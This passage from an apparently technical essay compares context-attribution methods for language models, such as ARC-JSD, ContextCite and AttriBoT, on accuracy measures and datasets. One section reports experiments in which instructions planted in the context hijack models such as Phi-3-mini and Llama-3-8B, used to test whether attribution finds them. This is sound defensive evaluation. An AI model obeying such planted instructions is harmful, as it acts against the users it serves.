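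LDS favours ContextCite, which fits its weights to the same kind of random ablations that LDS uses. It puts ARC-JSD at a disadvantage because JSD is never negative, so it can't distinguish sentences that make the response more likely from those that make it less likely. In the example with conflicting sentences about wings, the distracting sentence had a JSD of 0.141 and the supporting sentence 0.125. Those scores predict that the model is more likely to answer "two" with only the distracting sentence than with only the supporting one, but the actual probabilities were 0.2 and 0.95, respectively.

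### The direct comparison

The first version of the ARC-JSD paper compares the method with 256-run ContextCite on three datasets and four models: Qwen2 with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and Gemma2 with 2 and 9 billion. Over the twelve combinations, the gains in top-1 accuracy average 10.6 points, which Li and colleagues give as about 10.7. The results for Qwen2-7B were:

| Dataset | Questions | Sentences per context | ARC-JSD | ContextCite, 256 runs | Gain in points | Approximate 95% range |
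|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TyDi QA | 440 | 4.8 | 80.0% | 75.1% | 4.9 | −0.6 to 10.4 |
| HotpotQA | 1,000 | 51.1 | 82.3% | 68.4% | 13.9 | 10.2 to 17.6 |
| MuSiQue | 1,000 | 93.6 | 76.8% | 60.3% | 16.5 | 12.5 to 20.5 |

The last column is an estimate from the sample sizes. If the two methods had accuracies p₁ and p₂ on separate samples of n questions, the standard error of the gain would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

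This is 2.8 points for TyDi QA, 1.9 for HotpotQA and 2.0 for MuSiQue. The 95% range extends about two standard errors either way.

Both methods were tested on the same questions, and a question that one method gets wrong is likely to be one the other gets wrong too, so the true ranges are probably narrower. On TyDi QA, the gain would be statistically significant if the share of questions that only one method got right was below about 28%. The two accuracies alone don't determine that share, so the gain for this model could still be due to chance. The gains on HotpotQA and MuSiQue are far too large to be due to chance.

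Top-1 accuracy is also a lenient test for questions that need several facts. The top-ranked sentence has to match only one of the gold sentences, so a method could score 100% on HotpotQA without ever finding the others.

The version published at the International Conference on Learning Representations adds three baselines: ContextCite with 32 runs, MIRAGE, and ALTI-Logit, which tracks each input token's contribution to the output through the model's layers. It also replaces the table with plots of accuracy against computation. ARC-JSD has the highest accuracy on MuSiQue with all four models. The text still gives an average gain of 10.7 points, but the plot beside it covers only MuSiQue, where the gain over ContextCite had been 16.5 points with Qwen2-7B alone. It is therefore unclear which comparisons the later average includes, so the original table is still more useful evidence.

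### What caused the gain

ARC-JSD differs from ContextCite in what it measures and in which sentences it deletes, and either difference could have produced the gain. Measuring the drop in log-probability when each sentence is left out would have helped separate their effects, but this method isn't among the reported baselines.

JSD itself may have contributed little to the gain. Li and colleagues remark that deleting the sentence with the highest JSD lowers the answer's likelihood the most. If that were true for every response, ranking sentences by the drop in log-probability would give the same top-1 accuracy, and the whole gain would come from deleting sentences one at a time. But they were probably describing a general tendency, so JSD could still account for some of the gain.

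A shortage of runs can't explain ContextCite's lower accuracy on TyDi QA. The dataset's contexts are so short that 256 runs cover nearly every subset of sentences several times. With five sentences, the chance of missing even one subset is about 1%. Some contexts are longer than average, but ContextCite still has few weights to estimate for them.

Averaging over subsets might explain it, though. Suppose every sentence in an encyclopedia passage names the subject, but only one gives the answer. Deleting any other sentence from the full passage has little effect, but when most of the passage is missing, a sentence that only names the subject may make the response much more probable. ContextCite would give that sentence a high weight, and it could outrank the gold sentence even with unlimited runs.

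The gain is larger for longer contexts, as we would expect if ContextCite had too few runs for them. With 94 sentences, many more irrelevant sentences could outweigh the correct one by chance. However, HotpotQA and MuSiQue, unlike TyDi QA, also require several facts. A linear fit gives lower scores than leave-one-out to sentences that an answer needs together, so noise can more easily push irrelevant sentences above them.

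Repeating the ContextCite test with 512 and 1,024 runs would help distinguish these explanations. If ContextCite's accuracy rose towards ARC-JSD's, the original test had too few runs. If it levelled off well below that, the cause would have to be the averaging, the LASSO penalty or the choice of what to measure.

### Results on log-probability drop and LDS

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on TyDi QA, HotpotQA and news summaries, using Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. For each sentence of a response, they deleted the one, three or five context sentences that each method ranked highest. With only 32 runs of the model, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, attention weights, gradients and a search for sentences with similar meaning. More runs improved its results, and its linear datamodeling score (LDS) was high throughout.

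No method can beat leave-one-out on a single deletion, so ContextCite can only show an advantage with three or five deletions. The results were similar for Mistral-7B and, in a smaller test, for Llama-3-70B. Attention weights did almost as well as ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini.

These results don't contradict those in the ARC-JSD paper, even on shared datasets, because the measures are different and the ContextCite tests used much longer TyDi QA contexts.

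Liu and colleagues instead tested how well each method recovers the sentences with exceptionally high leave-one-out scores under a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They used mean average precision, which averages the precision at the rank of each correct sentence. For example, if the two correct sentences rank first and fourth, the precisions are 1 and 2/4, which average 0.75. On HotpotQA, SQuAD 2.0 and QASPER, AttriBoT could match ContextCite's accuracy with orders of magnitude less computation.

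This test favours AttriBoT. Liu and colleagues describe ContextCite's surrogate as an approximation of leave-one-out scores, but its weights estimate each sentence's effect when about half the sentences are missing, so they can differ from leave-one-out scores without being wrong.

The same paper compares exact leave-one-out, the baseline missing from the ARC-JSD test, with human labels on HotpotQA. Its results aren't comparable with those from the ARC-JSD test because they come from much larger models and use a different accuracy measure.

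The two papers may also divide the text differently. HotpotQA contexts average 51.1 pieces in the ARC-JSD paper, but 41.2 sentences and 9.9 paragraphs in the AttriBoT paper. The difference between the first two figures equals the number of paragraphs, so Li and colleagues probably count each document's title as a separate piece. A top-ranked title would then count as an error even if removing it affected the response.

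The July 2026 study by Trinh and colleagues, which doesn't include ARC-JSD, reports both deletion measures for ContextCite and AttriBoT:

| Model | Dataset | Drop, top 1 deleted: ContextCite / AttriBoT | Drop, top 5 deleted: ContextCite / AttriBoT | LDS: ContextCite / AttriBoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | TyDi QA | 64.2 / 38.9 | 126.6 / 51.6 | 0.97 / 0.88 |
| Llama-3-8B | HotpotQA | 41.7 / 23.3 | 86.8 / 31.8 | 0.87 / 0.76 |
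| Llama-3-8B | News summaries | 52.8 / 52.5 | 155.8 / 141.2 | 0.94 / 0.85 |
| Qwen3-8B | TyDi QA | 61.7 / 99.8 | 120.0 / 146.4 | 0.96 / 0.94 |
| Qwen3-8B | HotpotQA | 45.2 / 92.2 | 92.2 / 126.4 | 0.87 / 0.85 |
| Qwen3-8B | News summaries | 51.9 / 104.9 | 150.5 / 278.3 | 0.94 / 0.87 |
| Qwen3-32B | TyDi QA | 40.9 / 41.1 | 55.8 / 54.6 | 0.90 / 0.88 |
| Qwen3-32B | HotpotQA | 26.5 / 27.0 | 40.1 / 38.2 | 0.77 / 0.75 |
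| Qwen3-32B | News summaries | 55.9 / 64.0 | 163.6 / 168.6 | 0.85 / 0.84 |

ContextCite has the higher LDS in all nine rows, and AttriBoT has the larger single-deletion drop in all six Qwen rows. Trinh and colleagues conclude that, on each measure, the method that works most like that measure tends to score higher. The Qwen3-32B results fit this explanation well. AttriBoT is slightly ahead after one deletion, but ContextCite overtakes it after five on both question-answering datasets.

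The Llama results on TyDi QA are harder to explain. When only one sentence is deleted, no method can beat exact leave-one-out, which AttriBoT approximates. Yet deleting AttriBoT's top sentence caused only about 60% of the drop that deleting ContextCite's did. Either AttriBoT's shortcuts often missed the most important sentence, or the two methods weren't scoring the same responses in the same way. AttriBoT did better with Qwen3-8B on HotpotQA, where deleting its top sentence had at least as much effect as deleting ContextCite's top five, even though ContextCite's scores predicted random deletions slightly better. Because the gaps are large in both directions, software details may matter as much as the methods.

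Trinh and colleagues propose a measure based on correct answers instead of probabilities. They calculate how much of the context's benefit the top passages provide on their own and how much disappears without them, then take the geometric mean of the two shares. TracLLM did best in seven of nine settings on their cybersecurity questions. For the top passage with Qwen3-32B, it scored 0.46, compared with 0.20 for both ContextCite and AttriBoT. But this measure also favours one method, TracLLM, because TracLLM scores passages in the same two ways, by deleting them and by giving them to the model alone.

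### Whether gold sentences measure cause

Gold sentences show where a reader could find the answer, but the model may have got it elsewhere. In one of Cohen-Wang and colleagues' examples, Llama-3-8B was asked which political party Sir Robert Askin represented, and it correctly answered the Liberal Party of Australia. No sentence in the article scored above 0.04, compared with 34.3 for the top sentence in one of their news summaries, so the model had probably learned the answer in training.

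The dataset includes only questions that the article can answer, so a supporting sentence must exist. A top-1 test would still require ContextCite to rank that sentence first, even though the scores suggest that no single sentence mattered much. Success on such questions depends on tiny differences between scores.

Wrong answers also affect the scores. If a model misreads one sentence and ignores the gold one, a method that correctly identifies the misread sentence is marked wrong. Li and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to check the responses for which ARC-JSD's top sentence was a gold one, and it classified about 99% of them as correct. The top-1 figures therefore reflect both how often the model answered correctly and how often ARC-JSD found the cause. Reporting top-1 accuracy separately for right and wrong answers would show how much each contributes.

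The same check implies that Qwen2-7B answered at least 76% of the MuSiQue questions correctly. That seems high for a small model on questions that combine several facts, and a lenient judge may partly explain it.

Planting an instruction in the context gives a clearer cause. If the model obeys an instruction that it would otherwise have had no reason to follow, the planted sentence almost certainly produced the response. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used three sets of attacks:

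| Model and attack | ContextCite ranks it first | ContextCite ranks it in the top three |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini, instructions written by hand | 90% | 100% |
| Phi-3-mini, text optimised by computer | 85% | 85% |
| Llama-3-8B, text optimised by computer | 98.8% | 100% |

The two Phi-3-mini sets are small, with 20 and 22 examples, while the Llama set has 91 successful attacks.

Even here, one of ContextCite's supposed errors may have been correct. An attack was meant to make Phi-3-mini refuse to summarise an article about Tupper Lake in New York. ContextCite gave the highest score to a sentence about a Vietnam War protester who set himself on fire, rather than to the attack. The model still refused when the researchers removed the attack, so that sentence may well have caused the refusal.

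Planted instructions are easier to find than ordinary facts because they usually have a large effect on the whole response. In one failure, the attack only made the model mention a different type of pool game, and the planted sentence did not rank first.

### What replaces a deleted sentence

The log-probability drop and LDS need no human labels, but both depend on what the tester puts in place of the missing text. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) show this problem with images in *Back to the Baseline*. They ranked more than 15 attribution methods by how quickly an image classifier's prediction weakened as they replaced the pixels each method rated most important. The replacements included zeros, average values, random noise and shuffled pixels. Changing the replacement substantially changed which methods ranked highest.

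They also proved that this happens with a simple linear model. If the output is 3x₁ + x₂, with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 5, replacing an input with zero lowers the output by 3 for x₁ and by 5 for x₂, so x₂ seems more important. Adding random noise with an average of ½ changes the output by an average of 1.5 for x₁ and 0.5 for x₂, so x₁ seems more important. The best method multiplies each weight by its input when inputs are replaced with zero, but uses the weights alone when noise is added.

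A related test begins with a fully replaced image and restores the most important pixels first. Its rankings were more stable, but Picard and colleagues don't consider it more reliable, because methods earned 80% of their score while the images were still very unlike those the classifier normally sees.

Language models may be less sensitive to this problem, since a prompt with one sentence missing is still an ordinary prompt. Removing half the sentences makes the text less natural, because it can leave pronouns that refer to nothing and conclusions without their reasons. ContextCite and LDS both rely on contexts like these, so a high LDS shows that the scores predict the model's behaviour on texts with many sentences missing, which may differ from its behaviour on the original.

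For text too, alternatives to deletion could produce different rankings. Consider a model that learned in training that a library opened in 1932 and also receives a context that says so:

- **Deleting the sentence** changes little, because the model still remembers the date.
- **Replacing it with a placeholder** keeps the rest of the text in position, but might lead the model to say that the information is missing.
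- **Replacing it with an unrelated sentence** also keeps the length similar, but might introduce a distraction.
- **Changing the date to 1950** would probably lead the model to answer "1950", so the probability of "1932" would fall sharply.

The same sentence could rank near the bottom when the test is deleting it and first when the test is changing a date in it. Both results would be correct, because deletion tests whether the model needed the sentence, while changing a fact tests whether the model follows what the sentence states.

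In the HotpotQA tests, Cohen-Wang and colleagues kept a document's title as long as at least one of the document's sentences remained. If the title names the person the question is about, deleting the sentence that introduces that person may have little effect. Removing the title as well could make the sentence look much more important.

### The missing experiment

The comparison between ARC-JSD and ContextCite covers only two of four possible combinations:

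| Quantity measured | Single deletions | Linear fit to random subsets |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the response | Missing | ContextCite |
| JSD between distributions | ARC-JSD | Missing |

The upper-left combination is the standard leave-one-out log-probability drop, which can be computed from the runs that ARC-JSD already makes. On HotpotQA, ARC-JSD scored 82.3% and ContextCite 68.4%, a difference of 13.9 points. If the log-probability drop scored 81%, single deletions would account for 12.6 of those points and JSD for 1.3. If it scored 70%, JSD would account for 12.3.

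The lower-right combination would fit ContextCite's linear formula to JSD. It would show whether JSD helps as much with random subsets as with single deletions, or only with single deletions. All four methods would have to use the same responses and the same division into sentences.

Comparing JSD with the log-probability drop also requires a measure of accuracy that favours neither. Single-deletion drop is unsuitable because the log-probability drop scores best on it by definition. LDS also favours the log-probability drop, because LDS measures how well a method predicts the response's probability. Gold sentences don't have this bias, but they need to match more closely the sentences that actually caused the response. Researchers could write passages about invented people and places, so that the model can't answer from memory, and state each fact only once. If the model answers correctly,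 it must have used the sentences that contain the facts. Repeating some of the facts would show how each method handles duplicates.

Such a test wouldn't have to be large. Let d be the difference in accuracy between two methods and q the share of questions on which exactly one of them is right. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of questions needed is about

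$$n \approx \frac{7.85\,(q - d^2)}{d^2}$$

JSD and the log-probability drop would probably agree on most questions, because they use the same deletions. If exactly one were right on 5% of questions, about 970 questions would be enough to detect a difference of two percentage points in accuracy. The HotpotQA and MuSiQue samples in the original test are slightly larger than that.
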